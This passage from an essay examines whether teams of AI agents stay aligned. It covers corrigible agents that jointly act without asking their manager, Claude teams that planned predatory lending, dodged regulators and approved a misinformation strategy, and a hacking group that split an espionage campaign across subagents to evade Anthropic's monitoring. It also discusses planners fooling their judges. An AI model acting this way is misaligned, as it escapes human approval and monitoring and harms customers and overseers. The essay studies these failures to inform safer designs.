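- **Subgoals.** An agent that builds houses may hand the stairs to a subsystem. That subsystem should care about stairs only as part of a house, but it can't carry the whole plan for the house, or the division would save nothing.
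- **Pointers.** It is hard to ask a part to do something without also rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that it has done it.
- **Search.** At some point people run out of ways to divide a problem and resort to trial and error. The search may then turn up a solution that is itself an optimiser.

The first two look manageable when people design every part deliberately. Search is harder because the score used in the search may differ from what people want, and the solution's aim may differ from that score.

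Testing can't rule out the second error. Take programs of length $L$ that are supposed to print 1 forever, where printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Some will print 1 for a long time before their first 0. Let $B(L)$ be the longest that any of these takes. Someone who can only watch the output has to watch for $B(L)$ steps to be sure that a program is safe, and $B(L)$ grows faster than any computable function. That is the worst case, where nobody can read the programs. The pharmacist is better off because her procedures are in plain English, but reading a page of instructions doesn't tell her what fifty workers will do when they follow it.

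### The bureaucracy objection

In a discussion of why researchers had mostly stopped talking about Christiano's security proposals, one commenter said the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

Wentworth argues that legibility doesn't carry over from parts to wholes either. He understands transistors, how to wire them into a processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, but not what goes on inside the trained network. He makes an exception for alignment. If the members of a group want the group to be aligned and are capable enough to predict what it will do, they can adjust their own behaviour until it is aligned. Workers who each have ten minutes and one question can't do this. Overseeing each worker may achieve as little as checking each logic gate in a computer that is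 running a malicious program.

A defender of factored cognition replied that a safe combination has to be designed, and that people can choose parts and connections that keep the whole understandable, as they have done with chip factories, the Linux kernel and military operations. On this view the problem is mostly engineering, and the main danger is that equally powerful opaque systems will be easier to build. Software engineers also routinely cope with vague specifications and components that interact unexpectedly, so the lack of a precise specification for each model isn't an entirely new problem.

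These examples refute the strong claim that large systems of simple parts always become incomprehensible, but they are weaker evidence about a tree of workers. Programmers have revised the Linux kernel's division of labour for decades, while a tree needs a new one for each question. A faulty kernel module also doesn't usually try to get around the rest of the system, as a worker might. Another participant doubted that people understand even the existing examples well enough to give firm guarantees.

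Wentworth also thinks plain language is a weak connection between parts. People rarely disagree about what "tree" means, but clients often fail to tell a seller what they want. The pharmacist who forgot to ask about allergies had that problem, which better English wouldn't have solved.

### Corrigible agents that don't make a corrigible group

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that individually corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible. Their definition is narrower than Christiano's. They call an agent corrigible if it values waiting for a person's approval at least as much as acting without approval or switching itself off.

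In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign, ask the manager, or cancel. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes chooses badly. Both agents will get the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest, but each is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60. The first agent expects these payoffs:

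| First agent | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Asks | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Cancels | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent cancels, the first prefers to ask. If the second launches, the first launches too, because the manager might otherwise leave the "bad" campaign running alone with the whole budget. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

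The cause is the shared budget. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two actions together is simply the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are. Otherwise, what matters is how much an agent's action adds, given what the others do. If that contribution has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how erratic the manager is, the agent defers when

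$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent stops asking when the benefit it expects from acting exceeds a limit. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects a benefit of 0.4 will ask. If acting alongside the other agent adds 0.15, the expected benefit rises to 0.55 and the agent acts without asking. For the first advertising agent, the expected contribution is about 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.16.

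The agents in this model choose at the same time, can't communicate, and never update their beliefs, so real agents might do better or worse. The result also matters less for workers who only answer questions than for agents that can act on the world.

### Teams of aligned models

The most direct test so far comes from an Anthropic paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It compared single models with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client in a situation modelled on a real enforcement action by a US agency, and ethics meant following principles from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude on. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender, where ethics meant avoiding misinformation,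 or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where it meant avoiding missed cases.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than a single model. In a blog post, Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single model refused to target the most profitable customers, since this would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans, and it planned ways to reduce attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single model scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

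Models did the main grading of the proposals, but human raters who didn't know which system wrote each proposal also scored single models higher on ethics than teams, with averages of 0.72 and 0.38 across 74 proposals. Single models refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but removing them only reduced the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did those jobs and ignored everything else. As in the allergy example, nobody wrote the constraint into the subtask, so it was lost. Second, agents that didn't share the concerns ignored emails from those that did, then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation.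 The second agent had built a more balanced system itself but approved the request without comment.

Rearranging the teams made little difference in 90 variations, and simple review steps didn't close the gap. A newer model helped a great deal on some tasks:

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
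| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

So better parts can make a better whole, but no one could have predicted from the single model's scores which gaps would close. The effect also doesn't appear in every case. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues chose tasks to bring out a conflict, and claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist.

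*Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. Adding more agents prompted to behave well made groups less dysfunctional in English but more dysfunctional in Japanese, by the paper's own measure. The finding is about prompts, not training, and needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Someone can also split a task deliberately to hide its harmful purpose. Anderson describes a hacking group that got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks for Claude subagents. Every subagent in such a scheme could be honest, legible and well-intentioned.

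### Where teams of agents break down

Studies of ordinary failures also find that many problems arise between agents. The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what seems to be its first version, in which human experts studied five agent frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the later collection has 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model.

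The definitions in this table follow *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026). The rates come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents' transcripts. The first rate is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents depart from the task or their role, or have no rule for when to stop | 44.2% |
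| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents restart the conversation, drift off the task or ignore each other | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Agents check the work inadequately or wrongly | 23.5% |

"Misalignment" here refers to poor coordination, not to the agents' values. The percentages are rough, and *Maat* (2026) warns that MAST's figures have changed between revisions. The categories also don't rule out faults in individual agents. Cases where agents ignored explicit instructions make up 11.8% of the failures and are all classified under system design, but a better model might have followed those instructions.

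Cemri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that better models won't be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed." In the first version of their study, they also tried clearer roles and better coordination, and found that these weren't enough by themselves.

The kind of failure seems to depend on how the agents are connected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from forecasting. In a pipeline, later agents produced a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, a correct minority view disappeared. These are individual cases, but they suggest that a tree, where answers pass upwards, will be especially prone to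 the pipeline's failure.

MAST's teams shared a workspace, unlike workers in a tree. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep their own context. Its classification does not include problems such as losing the conversation history. The remaining failures include treating an unchecked claim as confirmation and "detection without consequence", which would occur if a worker noticed the antifungal but the warning never changed the pharmacist's answer.

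### Conditions on the split itself

Even when the workers are honest and legible, safety therefore also depends on dividing the question in a suitable way. Ought favours process-based supervision, which requires understandable steps, but that requirement would not rule out the pharmacist's two questions about values and actions.

Shen and colleagues add that the division has to preserve constraints that apply to the whole task. The pharmacist could do this by asking every worker for anything else she should know. Workers would learn nothing about the original question from this request, because it is the same every time. But it would let them send back almost anything, and a worker who sees one page may not know what would harm the patient.

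Another condition limits which questions the subagents in the tree may ask. They would need the overseer's permission to ask for the best action according to a list of values, or for a better procedure for the tree to follow. This would block the examples from Christiano and Vaniver, but the tree would lose some of the abilities that make a large tree worth building. Someone would also have to recognise these questions when they are worded differently.

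For agents that take actions, Agrawal and colleagues suggest keeping their effects roughly additive, perhaps by giving each campaign its own budget or rewarding agents for waiting together. According to research on subsystem alignment, a design also shouldn't depend on its parts being equally capable. If the part that makes plans becomes much more capable than the part that judges how well they are working, fooling the judge may become the easiest way to succeed.

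Checks at each handoff can stop some errors from being passed on. *Maat* uses fixed rules for these checks, such as requiring every message to contain certain fields, so that the checker can't be persuaded to change its verdict. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking components can't replace checking the system, and that reports of bad effects must reach someone who can act on them. The agents who objected to the consultancy's proposals had nobody like that to tell.

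Checking the whole system is easiest when someone can score the result, as Shen and colleagues could by counting missed sepsis cases. Nobody can score a transit plan that way, so developers would have to test the tree on easier questions and hope that it behaves the same way on the hard ones.
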